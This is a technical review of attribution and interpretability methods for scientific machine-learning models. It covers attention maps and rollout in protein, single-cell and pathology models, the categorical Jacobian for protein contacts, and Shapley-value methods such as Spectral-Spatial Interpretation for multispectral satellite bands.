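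Attention weights have no sign, so a heavily weighted position may count against the prediction. They are also the same whichever output the researcher wants to explain. In later layers, a high weight on a token may reflect information from other positions, as with Grad-CAM. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) adds that attention maps leave out the feed-forward blocks, which do much of a transformer's computation, and the skip connections, which carry information past the attention heads.

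### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers who study language models have argued about these maps since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. As Šula recounts, they found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that quite different weights could often produce the same prediction. Pruthi and colleagues then trained models to put very little attention on certain features while still relying on them, and the resulting maps misled human evaluators.

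Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, accept that equating attention with explanation is wrong, but cite Wiegreffe and Pinter, among others, for the view that attention can still offer plausible and meaningful interpretations. Each objection has a reasonable reply. Gradients are a questionable standard because they can be zero for an input that matters, as with the gene that has two switches. If two positions hold the same value vector, any division of weight between them gives the same output, but the weights may still matter for other inputs. A model trained to produce misleading maps is weak evidence about models that weren't trained to do so.

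These replies show that an attention map might be informative, but a scientist still has to check whether a particular map is. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, misleading maps looked convincing, so a map can't be trusted on sight. Hunklinger and Ferruz separate the claim that attention matches known biology from the claim that the model uses it, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two.

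### Combining heads and layers

A large transformer has hundreds of heads, each with its own attention map. The simplest summary is the average over the H heads in a layer, Ā = (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ. Averaging can hide the weights of a specialised head. If one of 20 heads gives a position a weight of 0.8 and the others give it 0.01, the average is about 0.05.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, also combines the layers:

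1. Average the heads in each layer to get Ā.
2. Compute Â = ½Ā + ½I, where I is the identity matrix. This represents the skip connection, which carries each position's own vector forward.
3. Multiply the matrices from the last layer back to the first, R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂Â₁.
4. Read the row of R for the position that feeds the prediction, often a summary token.

Suppose a model has two tokens and two identical layers, with average attention weights of (0.2, 0.8) in the first row and (0.6, 0.4) in the second. Adding the skip connection changes the rows to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). Multiplying this matrix by itself gives a first row of (0.48, 0.52), so the second token's score falls from 0.8 in the raw attention to 0.52. With 12 such layers, both rows would be about (0.43, 0.57), and the map would no longer depend on which position the researcher was explaining.

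Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the predicted probability. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each input. Its correlation was 0.70, but the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

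The improvement almost disappeared in DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The last layer's correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Good results on a tiny model trained for one task are therefore weak evidence about a large pretrained one. Rollout also cannot distinguish between outputs, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so an image classifier gets the same map for "flooded" and "not flooded". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets the product as a description of how attention spreads information, not as the exact evolution of the model's internal vectors.

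Gradient-weighted attention addresses several of these problems. Šula describes a widely used version called TransMM, developed by Chefer and colleagues:

1. Choose a target logit y and run a backward pass to get ∂y/∂A for every head.
2. Multiply each weight by its derivative, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads to get a matrix E for each layer.
3. Start with R = I and update it through the layers with R ← R + ER.
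4. Read the summary token's row of R.

The multiplication helps because oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, so

Aᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ vⱼ · ∂y/∂oᵢ.

The right-hand side includes the value vector, and its derivative depends on the later layers and the chosen output. In the example with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, it would give contributions of 0.09 and 0.36. But the scores still vanish where the output has levelled off, and, like Grad-CAM, the method discards evidence against the class.

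Šula tested an extension of TransMM that adjusts the attention maps using features a second network extracts from the model's internal vectors. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and everyday photographs, it improved one measure of faithfulness by 9.7 to 43 per cent, depending on the dataset, so even the gradient-weighted maps had left out information relevant to the predictions.

### Tokens that absorb attention

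Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot set them all to zero. It can still output almost nothing by putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. They are often special tokens, the first token in a sequence or patches of plain background. If a start token takes 0.95 of the weight, the whole DNA sequence shares the remaining 0.05. Deleting the start token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 multiplies them by 20, which can make trivial differences look important.

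Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector helps identify a sink, because the product is small despite the large weight. This check needs the value vectors as well as the attention maps, so it is best to save both.

Models that generate text or other sequences often have a causal mask, which restricts each position to information from earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour early tokens in these models, since more positions can draw on them, and recommend correcting for this. *AtMan* (2023) also found large artefacts at the last two image patches when it applied rollout to a generative model that takes images as input, possibly because of the mask. A scientist who saw a bright corner in the rollout map of a satellite image would need to rule out this artefact before looking for an explanation on the ground.

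### Protein contacts in attention maps

Attention weights have been used most successfully to predict which amino acids touch in a folded protein. When one of two touching amino acids mutates, a compensating change in the other often preserves the fold, so the two positions tend to change together across related proteins. Biologists traditionally find these pairs by aligning many related sequences and fitting a Potts model, which assigns a coupling strength to every pair of positions.

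*BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) found that attention in five protein models aligned strongly with contacts in the deepest layers. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners*, turned this observation into a method. Their main model, ESM-1b, has about 650 million weights and 660 attention heads. For a protein of L amino acids, each head gives an L × L map. They first made each map symmetric by combining it with its transpose, since contact is mutual. They then applied the average product correction,

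M′ᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ − (Σₖ Mᵢₖ)(Σₖ Mₖⱼ) / Σₖₗ Mₖₗ.

This correction subtracts the value expected from the overall attention levels of positions i and j. If Mᵢⱼ were the product rᵢrⱼ, with one number r for each position, the correction would make every entry in the map zero. It therefore removes much of the effect of positions that receive strong attention from all positions.

Finally, Rao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the log-odds of contact as β₀ + Σₕ βₕM′ₕᵢⱼ. A penalty on coefficient size drove most of the coefficients to zero and left 102 heads in use. They trained the regression on 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842 others. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions among the L highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart. Gremlin is a program for fitting Potts models.

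| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, with alignments from ESM-1b's training data | 31.3 |
| Gremlin, with larger alignments | 39.3 |
| ESM-1b, highest-weighted head | 29.3 |
| ESM-1b, plain average of the ten highest-weighted heads | 38.5 |
| ESM-1b, regression trained on 20 known structures | 41.1 |
| ESM-1b, regression trained on Gremlin's predictions | 39.9 |

Twenty proteins are far too few for a linear regression to learn how proteins fold, and the last row used no known structures. ESM-1b must therefore have learned the contact information in pretraining. Another model, MSA Transformer, takes a whole alignment as input. *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* (2022) reports that contacts inferred from its attention are much less affected than those from Potts models by similarities due only to common ancestry.

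The regression is a probe trained on attention maps. It selects heads by how well they match known contacts, whether or not ESM-1b needs those heads to predict a hidden amino acid. Biologists can use the contacts without knowing whether the model needs the heads, but anyone explaining one of the model's predictions has to know this.

### The categorical Jacobian

The categorical Jacobian, the mutation scan that records every output, finds contacts without using attention. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, define it as

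J[i, a, j, b] = zⱼᵦ(x with amino acid a at position i) − zⱼᵦ(x),

where zⱼᵦ is the model's logit for amino acid b at position j. For a protein of 300 amino acids, this gives 300 × 20 × 300 × 20 = 36 million numbers. Zhang and colleagues centred the table, made it symmetric, took the square root of the sum of squares over the 400 pairs of amino acids, and applied the average product correction. In a Potts model, the same procedure returns the coupling strengths exactly, so the two kinds of model can be compared directly.

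They tested the method on 1,431 proteins using the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b. Among the top L/2 long-range pairs, 80 per cent were contacts, against 67 per cent for a conventional linear model fitted to alignments and 87 per cent for a supervised predictor that uses ESM-2's attention. Tiny changes to the one-hot input gave worse contact maps than full substitutions, so a plain gradient is a poor replacement for the full scan here, even though it takes much less compute.

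*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) compared the Jacobian with a plain average of ten attention heads, chosen using ten proteins with known structures. The main test used 29 proteins whose structures appeared after ESM-2's training data and which had no close match in a large sequence database. With the 650-million-weight version of ESM-2, the average of ten heads scored 0.459, the best single head 0.396 and the Jacobian 0.369. The average needs one run of the model per protein, while the Jacobian needs about 19L. But the Jacobian needs no known structures, so it is still useful when none are available for choosing heads.

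Both methods had scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher on Zhang and colleagues' proteins, many of which probably had close relatives in the training data. The scores may also have dropped partly because the other proteins were harder. A high score on proteins similar to those in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how well either method will work on new ones.

Neither method worked on ProGen2, a protein model with a causal mask. In the version with 6.4 billion parameters, the average of the best heads scored 0.112. To test models that lack suitable logits, Thorstenson measured how far each position's internal vector moved after a mutation. This variant had a correlation of about 0.95 with the standard Jacobian on ESM-2 but scored only 0.056 on ProGen2. Results may also differ for other kinds of sequence. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with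 REDIAL* found the categorical Jacobian noisy on RNA models and got a clearer signal by perturbing the embeddings.

### How the models find contacts

Accurate contact predictions do not show how a model made them. Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two short segments that touch, then gradually revealed more of the sequence. Revealing amino acids next to the segments was about three times as effective at restoring the predicted contact as revealing the same number at random. In one protein, ESM-2 missed the contact with 13 neighbouring amino acids visible on each side and recovered it fully with 14. They concluded that the model recognises pairs of familiar motifs and has not learned the physics of folding.

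Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether protein models use only the statistics that a Potts model uses. They swapped the names of the 20 amino acids consistently, as in a substitution cipher. This preserves every correlation between positions, and their Potts-type baseline returned exactly the same contacts. ESM-2 kept an average of only 1.5 per cent of its original top predictions across nine proteins. When they swapped only chemically similar amino acids, which changed 15 of the 20 names, it kept 65.5 per cent. The supervised predictor that reads ESM-2's attention failed in the same way.

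Batra and Keluskar conclude that the unfamiliarity of renamed proteins does not fully explain why ESM-2 fails on them. They measured how improbable each sequence was under the model. Once six amino acids had been renamed at random, further renaming barely worsened this measure, but the overlap between ESM-2's predicted contacts and its original ones fell from 35.4 per cent to 1.5. The predictions for real proteins remain as accurate as before, but a biologist can't cite that accuracy as proof that ESM-2 works by detecting coordinated mutations alone.

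### Gene regulation in single-cell models

Single-cell models provide the most extensive negative evidence. Their developers have suggested that attention between genes could reveal which genes regulate others. Kendiukhov (2026) examined this idea in scGPT and Geneformer with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests, reported in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*. The main experiments used a version of Geneformer with 316 million parameters and data from K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line, in which biologists had silenced one gene at a time.

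For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov scored every other gene by the attention between the two, then checked whether the genes that responded to the silencing had higher scores. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen responding gene outscores a randomly chosen non-responding one, with 0.5 expected by chance.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geneformer attention, layer 13 | 0.704 |
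| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| Variance of the responding gene's activity | 0.881 |
| Mean, variance and share of zero readings, combined | 0.895 |
| The same three features plus attention | 0.895 |

The simple features in the last three rows describe only the gene that might respond, not the gene that was silenced. They do well because some genes change in response to almost any disturbance. Adding attention changed the combined score by −0.0004. The dataset, with 559,720 gene pairs, was large enough to detect a change of 0.005.

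Attention did reflect known biology. Physical interactions between proteins were clearest in early layers. Known regulatory relationships were clearest in late layers, where attention identified them with an AUROC of 0.75. But attention added almost nothing to predictions of responses in RPE1 cells, which come from the human retina. The three simple features scored 0.942 there, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001. Had Kendiukhov compared attention only with correlation, it would have looked successful, because it scored 0.747 and correlation scored 0.658.

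The title's claim that attention captures co-expression is less well supported than the finding that attention adds nothing to the prediction of responses, which held across several statistical models and ways of splitting the data. In one analysis, adjusting for expression removed about 76 per cent of attention's above-chance signal for known regulatory pairs, but in another, which covered the separation between layers, 97 per cent of the regulatory signal survived an adjustment for expression. Seven of 18 individual regulators also showed a robust signal.

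### What the ablation showed

To test whether the apparently regulatory heads matter, Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads in Geneformer by how well their attention recovered known regulatory pairs, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads did not significantly lower the AUROC, which stayed between 0.701 and 0.704. Replacing the top heads' attention weights with equal weights also had no effect. Removing 20 random heads lowered the AUROC to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop.

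Kendiukhov also measured the internal vectors and logits, because a null result would mean little if the interventions had barely changed the model. All the interventions changed both, and removing the top-ranked heads disturbed the logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads.

The ablations support only limited conclusions because the AUROC was calculated from attention scores read out of Geneformer, not from its prediction of the cell's response. If Kendiukhov read those scores at layer 13, as in the main comparison, removing heads in later layers could not have affected them. This would explain why removing all of layer 14 left the AUROC exactly unchanged. It might also explain why removing random heads had a larger effect, since the regulatory signal is strongest in late layers and a random selection includes more early heads. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study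 lacks a positive control, such as a known regulatory circuit that the method can recover, and that the ablations covered only Geneformer. The ablations undermine the idea that a few heads hold a regulatory network, but they don't show that the whole model lacks one.

### Heatmaps of pathology slides

In pathology models, attention often appears only in the aggregator, which combines the tile embeddings. A common design gives each tile t an attention weight aₜ and predicts the logit

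f = w · s + b, where s = Σₜ aₜhₜ.

Here hₜ is the tile's embedding and s represents the slide. Each tile contributes exactly aₜ(w · hₜ) to the sum, but the usual heatmap shows only aₜ. A tile with a weight of 0.3 and w · hₜ = −2 lowers the logit by 0.6, yet it appears brighter than one with a weight of 0.1 and w · hₜ = 5, which raises the logit by 0.5. A pathologist might take the brighter tile for the tumour when it is the main evidence against one.

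The colour scale can also mislead. Some software colours tiles by their rank within the slide, so a healthy slide has as many bright tiles as a cancerous one of the same size. Raw weights can mislead too, because they must sum to 1. If a tumour covers twice as many tiles, each of them gets about half the weight.

Pathologists can test a heatmap cheaply by removing tiles and rerunning the aggregator on the saved embeddings. If each tile's attention score depends only on that tile, the remaining weights rescale to sum to 1, and removing tile t changes the logit by

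aₜ w · (s − hₜ) / (1 − aₜ).

Removing a tile therefore lowers the logit only if the tile supports the diagnosis more strongly than the slide's weighted average. Removing a tile with very high attention can leave the logit unchanged if the tile's evidence matches that average. Comparing the drop from removing highly weighted tiles with the drop from removing random ones tests whether the weights identify the tiles that affect the model's output. Agreement with a pathologist's outline of the tumour is a separate test of plausibility.

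### Models without an attention matrix

Many scientific models have no attention weights. ConvCastNet and ChromBPNet are convolutional, and GraphCast passes messages along the edges of a graph. Evo 2 combines convolutional layers with a few attention layers, so its attention maps show only part of how information moves between bases. Fast implementations of standard transformers often save memory by not storing the full attention matrix, so a researcher may have to switch to a slower implementation to see it.

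State-space models such as Mamba carry a running summary along the sequence. In a simple version with one number per position, the summary is hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ and the output is yₜ = cₜhₜ. Expanding this gives

yₜ = Σₛ cₜ(aₛ₊₁aₛ₊₂ ⋯ aₜ)bₛxₛ, summed over s ≤ t.

The number multiplying xₛ plays the same role as an attention weight from t to s, although it can be negative and the numbers need not sum to 1. If every a is 0.9, the contribution from ten positions back shrinks to about 35 per cent of its original size. A researcher can plot these numbers as a heatmap, but like attention weights, they describe only one layer and don't account for later layers or the chosen output.

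Mutation scans and the categorical Jacobian avoid the problem because they need only a model's inputs and outputs. They also allow a fairer comparison between a transformer and a convolutional model, since researchers can give both the same mutations. Thorstenson notes that researchers have already applied the Jacobian to Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2.

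## Shapley values for spectral bands

A mutation scan works on a model of any design, but it changes one input at a time, so it misses inputs that are redundant with each other. Neighbouring bands in a multispectral image tend to rise and fall together, so a model can often get much of the same information from either one. Shapley values account for this redundancy by measuring what each band adds to every possible combination of the others.

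### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the target output when the model receives only the bands in a set S, minus its output when it receives none of them. With n bands in all, the Shapley value of band i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of bands in S. The second bracket is what band i adds to S. The first is the share of all orderings of the bands in which exactly the bands in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a band adds when the bands join one at a time in random order.

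The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, restate for image bands. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference in output between the actual input and the reference. Symmetry gives equal scores to two bands that add the same amount to every set of other bands. The null-player axiom gives zero to a band that never changes the output. Additivity requires a band's score for the sum of two outputs to equal the sum of its scores for each output.

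The axioms determine how to divide the output once v(S) is known for every set, but not what the model should receive in place of the missing bands. Much of the difficulty with Shapley values comes from that choice.

### Three overlapping bands

Suppose a crop classifier uses three bands: red-edge (about 700 to 780 nm), where the reflectance of healthy leaves rises steeply; near-infrared, which leaf tissue reflects strongly; and short-wave infrared, which is sensitive to water and dry plant matter. Red-edge and near-infrared each raise the target output by 0.6 on their own, but by only 0.7 together. Short-wave infrared always adds 0.2, so all three bands raise the output by 0.9.

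The table gives the four terms in the formula for red-edge.

| Bands already present | Weight | Red-edge adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Near-infrared | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Short-wave infrared | 1/6 | 0.6 |
| Near-infrared and short-wave infrared | 1/3 | 0.1 |

The weighted sum is 0.35. Near-infrared gets the same score by symmetry, and short-wave infrared gets 0.2. Removing one band at a time from the full set reverses this order and ranks short-wave infrared highest.

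| Band | Alone | Shapley value | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-edge | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Near-infrared | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Short-wave infrared | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Red-edge and near-infrared overlap by 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5. The Shapley value subtracts half of this overlap from each band's score, while the removal test subtracts all of it from both, because whichever band remains still supplies the shared evidence. Short-wave infrared overlaps with no other band, so it scores 0.2 on every measure.

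An engineer who has to do without one band should use the removal scores, which correctly show that losing short-wave infrared causes the largest drop. These scores should not be added together, because losing both red-edge and near-infrared causes a drop of 0.7, not 0.2. An agronomist who wants to divide the prediction among the measurements behind it should use the Shapley values. Neither set of scores predicts how well a new model would do if trained without a band, as Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found for crop mapping in *Illusion of Explainability*.

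### Estimating the values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n bands. That is 64 subsets for the six bands of Prithvi-EO-2.0 and 8,192 for the 13 bands of a Sentinel-2 image, but about 10⁶⁰ for a hyperspectral sensor with 200 bands. Researchers therefore usually estimate the values.

Permutation sampling draws a random ordering of the bands, adds them in that order and records how much each one changes the output. Averaging these changes over many orderings gives an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orderings. The changes within each ordering add up to v for the full set, so even a poor estimate has the right total. The method only requires that the model can run with some of its bands replaced.

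Pairing each ordering with its reverse usually makes the estimate more accurate. When red-edge comes before near-infrared, red-edge gets 0.6 and near-infrared gets 0.1. The reversed ordering swaps these numbers, so each band averages 0.35. One pair is enough here because the bands interact only two at a time. Interactions among three or more bands need more pairs. Tahiliani and colleagues used 15 for each image.

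KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It runs the model on many sets of bands and fits an additive formula, in which each band contributes a fixed amount whenever it is present. The weight on a set of s bands is

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten bands, a set of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. If the regression includes every set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, whether or not the model is additive. With a sample of sets, they are only as good as the sample.

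In the three-band example, the fitted formula predicts 0.35 for red-edge alone, although the true value is 0.6. The coefficient is still the correct Shapley value, which averages the band's effect over different combinations of bands and so need not match its effect in any one of them.

Expected gradients, which many software packages offer in a version called GradientSHAP, needs a differentiable model. It averages Integrated Gradients over references drawn from real data:

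φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′),

with a new reference x′ and a new α between 0 and 1 for each sample. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the references.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Choi, 2026) traces Integrated Gradients to the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to divisible quantities. If we cut every band into thousands of thin slices and add all the slices in random order, the bands grow at nearly the same rate, which produces the straight line from the reference to the input. The Shapley value adds whole bands instead, which is why it and Integrated Gradients divided the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently. GradientSHAP and permutation sampling can therefore disagree even with unlimited samples.

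Gradients are often the only practical choice for very detailed spectra. *Turning spectra into images improves plant trait retrieval with 2D-CNNs* (2026) describes a small convolutional network that predicts plant traits from 1,721 bands. Estimating Shapley values from a single ordering of those bands would take more than 1,700 runs of the network, so the 50 steps the researchers used for Integrated Gradients were far fewer. They compared the scores with a physical model of how leaves and canopies reflect light, which tests whether the scores are plausible but not whether they show how the network uses the bands.

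### What replaces a missing band

Most models need a value for every band, so "missing" has to mean that something else fills the gap. Marginal removal fills it with values from other images, chosen without regard to the bands that remain. Conditional removal fills it with values that are likely given the bands that remain. If x_S holds the known bands and X is a random image from the dataset, the two definitions are

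marginal: average of f(x_S, the other bands of X),

conditional: average of f(X) over images whose bands in S equal x_S,

in both cases minus the average output over all images.

As an extreme case, suppose two bands, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and average 0, and both are 1 in the image being explained. Model A outputs x₁, and model B outputs 11x₁ − 10x₂. The models give the same output on every real image, so no test on real data can distinguish them.

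| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| B: 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 11 and −10 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Marginal removal correctly gives zero credit to the band that Model A ignores, but only by running the model on off-manifold inputs in which the two bands differ. Model B's large scores may therefore be accidents of training, like the DNA gradients that point off the simplex. Conditional removal avoids these inputs but gives half the credit to the band that Model A ignores.

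Marginal removal is better suited to claims about what a checkpoint responds to, while conditional removal is better suited to claims about what information the bands hold in the data. Both have drawbacks for real satellite images. Because the bands are closely correlated, marginal removal produces unrealistic spectra. Conditional removal requires a second model to predict the missing bands, and that model's errors affect the scores. Filling a band with zeros or its average is a form of marginal removal that uses one fixed value and takes little compute.

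Expected gradients has the same problem, even though it blends whole images. In the example, every blend of two real images keeps the bands equal, but Model B's bands still get scores of 11 and −10 because each derivative measures the effect of changing one band alone.

Some foundation models accept a varying number of bands. *Emerging Flexible Designs for Geospatial Multimodal Foundation Models* (Dias, Potnis et al., 2026) describes one, DOFA, which computes its first-layer weights from each band's wavelength and was pretrained on different sets of bands. A researcher can leave a band out of DOFA's input without supplying replacement values. Leaving a band out this way is probably closer to conditional removal, since DOFA learned in pretraining to use whichever bands are present. But a probe trained only on embeddings of complete images may perform poorly on the embedding of an incomplete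 one.

Researchers can also remove part of a band. *Mantis Shrimp* (2025) reports a Shapley analysis of its network, which uses images in several wavelength bands to estimate how far away galaxies are. The analysis removes only the target galaxy's own light in each band to measure how much that light affects the estimate. Removing the whole band would also have removed the neighbouring galaxies and the sky.

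### Bands, regions and positions

Shapley values depend on how finely the researcher divides the spectrum. Suppose the sensor in the three-band example records near-infrared light in three identical bands instead of one. The model's output for the real image is unchanged, but red-edge falls from 0.35 to 0.23. Each near-infrared band scores 0.16, which is less than short-wave infrared's 0.2, but the three together score 0.48, up from 0.35 for the single band. Near-infrared therefore ranks last if the bands are ranked individually and first if its three scores are added.

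Hyperspectral sensors split each region of the spectrum into dozens of narrow bands, which dilutes the Shapley value of each band. Treating each region as a single input avoids this and takes far fewer runs. *FOCUS* (Xiao, Tsaris and colleagues, 2025) suggests dividing leaf spectra into visible light (400–700 nm), red-edge (700–750 nm), near-infrared (750–1,100 nm) and short-wave infrared (above 1,100 nm). Researchers should base the boundaries on physics or the question being asked, and fix them before seeing any scores.

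Wide units also collect more credit than narrow ones. *Towards the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2025) studies simulated light from Earth-like planets, with one ultraviolet bin that covers a broad range of wavelengths. To account for width, it divides the size of each score by the width of its bin, which gives attribution per unit of wavelength. The total for a bin measures how much that bin contributed, and this density shows where in the spectrum the contribution is concentrated.

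A band may also matter in only one part of an image. Near-infrared might help separate a lake from its shore but not help over a town, and a single score for the whole image would hide this difference. Scoring each band at each position would show it, but an 8 × 8 grid with 13 bands has 832 units to score. A second problem is that ordinary Shapley values treat all these units alike.

Ma and colleagues give an example with two bands at position g and one at position h. If the output is 1 only when all three bands are present, each band scores 1/3, so position g gets 2/3 in total. If the output is 1 when the band at h and at least one band at g are present, the bands at g score 1/6 each, so position g gets 1/3. Both cases require both positions, but the credit for a position changes with how the bands within it interact. The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for members of groups,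 gives each position 1/2 in both cases.

### Spectral-Spatial Interpretation

Ma and colleagues published a different solution, called Spectral-Spatial Interpretation or SSI, in October 2026. SSI takes one grid cell g at a time and leaves the rest of the image as it is. For a set R of bands at that cell, it defines

w_g(R) = v(B_g with R added) − v(B_g),

where B_g contains all the bands at all the other cells. This is a small game with only as many players as there are bands, and SSI computes each band's Shapley value in it. The values at a cell add up to w_g for all its bands, which is exactly the change in the output when the reference replaces the whole cell.

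The Owen value also shares credit among the bands at a cell, but it averages over which other cells are present. On an 8 × 8 grid, the cell's real surroundings, with all 63 other cells present, get only 1/64 of the weight in that average. The Owen values for the whole image add up to the total output, while SSI's values generally don't.

No method can guarantee both the local totals and the total for the whole image. Suppose an image has two cells and one band, and the output is 1 only if both cells are present. Replacing either cell lowers the output by 1, so the two local totals add up to 2, but the output is 1. If either cell were enough, as with the gene's two switches, replacing one would not change the output, so both local totals would be 0 and the output would still be 1.

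The second case points to a weakness of SSI. SSI shares credit fairly among bands with overlapping information at one cell, but it treats cells with overlapping information as a removal test does, replacing one while the others remain. In a uniform forest image, the 63 remaining cells are similar to the replaced one, so every score may be small even though the model relies on the forest. SSI is the better choice for measuring what a band contributes at one place in an image, and the Owen value is better for dividing up the entire prediction.

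Ma and colleagues tested small models. For EuroSAT, a set of Sentinel-2 images in ten land-use classes, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with about 11 million weights, on all 13 bands. For burn scars, they trained a lightweight segmentation network on six bands. They then computed deletion curves by tracking the output as they removed bands at individual cells in order of score, and insertion curves by tracking it as they restored whole cells. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. In this comparison, RISE multiplies a spatial heatmap by a single score for each band.

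| Method | EuroSAT deletion | EuroSAT insertion | Burn scar deletion | Burn scar insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.140 | 0.732 | 0.155 | 0.664 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.210 | 0.662 | 0.216 | 0.629 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.208 | 0.661 | 0.215 | 0.632 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.210 | 0.550 |
| RISE | 0.213 | 0.709 | 0.289 | 0.613 |

SSI came first on all four measures, whether the reference was band averages or zeros. The deletion test suits SSI because deletion starts from a complete image, and SSI measures the effect of changes to an otherwise complete image. The insertion result is more persuasive because insertion starts with everything removed. KernelSHAP estimated 832 scores from only 3,712 sets on EuroSAT, so its poor results may come from too small a sample.

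Ma and colleagues' results suggest that a heatmap multiplied by one list of band scores loses fairly little compared with a full map, although they argue that it cannot replace one. When they reduced SSI's scores to that form, the deletion area rose from 0.140 to 0.168 on EuroSAT and from 0.155 to 0.166 on burn scars, still better than the full maps of the other methods in the table. With the zero reference, the simplified burn scar map did slightly better than the full one.

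Another test checked whether the highest-scoring bands were ones that remote-sensing specialists would expect. For burn scars, these were red and the two short-wave infrared bands. SSI's top three included 60 per cent of them on average, compared with 42 per cent for Integrated Gradients and 50 per cent for a random ranking. The list leaves out near-infrared because burning lowers it, but a sharp drop in near-infrared is strong evidence of a burn, and a network could well use it. A method that accurately reported this would score lower, so the test is a poor measure of faithfulness.

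Ma and colleagues compared SSI with the Owen value on burn scars, where 64 cells and six bands give 384 units. They estimated the Owen value from 200 orderings, which takes up to 76,800 model runs. SSI needed up to 4,480, about 6 per cent as many, and still did better on every measure they report. On ROAD, a removal test designed to reduce artefacts from the removal itself, the area after removing the highest-scoring units first was 0.114 for SSI and 0.128 for the Owen estimate, where lower is better.

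Part of the gap comes from sampling. The Owen estimate varies with both the order of the bands and the choice of surrounding cells, while the SSI estimate varies only with the order of the bands. The comparison shows that SSI is the better choice at these budgets, but not whether exact Owen values would rank the units worse than SSI does.

SSI's estimates are also rough. Ma and colleagues used ten orderings per cell and calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that no score on EuroSAT was off by more than 0.0067. The amount that a band added varied by at most 0.0093 between orderings, so this bound is about 70 per cent of the largest range. The actual errors are probably smaller, since the bound assumes the worst case. Ma and colleagues consider this precise enough because the bound is smaller than the gaps between methods' deletion scores, but those gaps are on a different scale. With six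 bands there is little reason to sample, because evaluating every set of bands takes 64 runs per cell, compared with up to 70 for ten orderings.

### Evidence from large models

There is little evidence about which bands geospatial foundation models rely on. Published Shapley and gradient scores for individual bands come mostly from small networks trained for one task, while studies of the large models tend to score something other than individual bands. *HyperSIGMA* (2024) describes a hyperspectral model with over a billion parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the ResNet-18 used to test SSI.

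Several studies apply SHAP to the embeddings from Google's AlphaEarth Foundations, which represent each location with 64 numbers. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) compares SHAP scores for the embeddings with those for raw optical and radar measurements in farmland mapping. In *From Landslide Conditioning Factors to Satellite Embeddings* (2026), a vision transformer predicts landslide risk from the embeddings in three regions. Dimensions 15, 17 and 48 ranked in the top 15 in all three regions, while only about one dimension would be expected to do so by chance.

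The landslide study calls these dimensions "bands" but stresses that they are learned and have no established physical meaning. The scores explain the second model, which takes the embeddings as input. A geologist cannot use them to determine whether AlphaEarth relied on near-infrared light or radar to produce dimension 48, because the attribution does not extend back to the satellite data.

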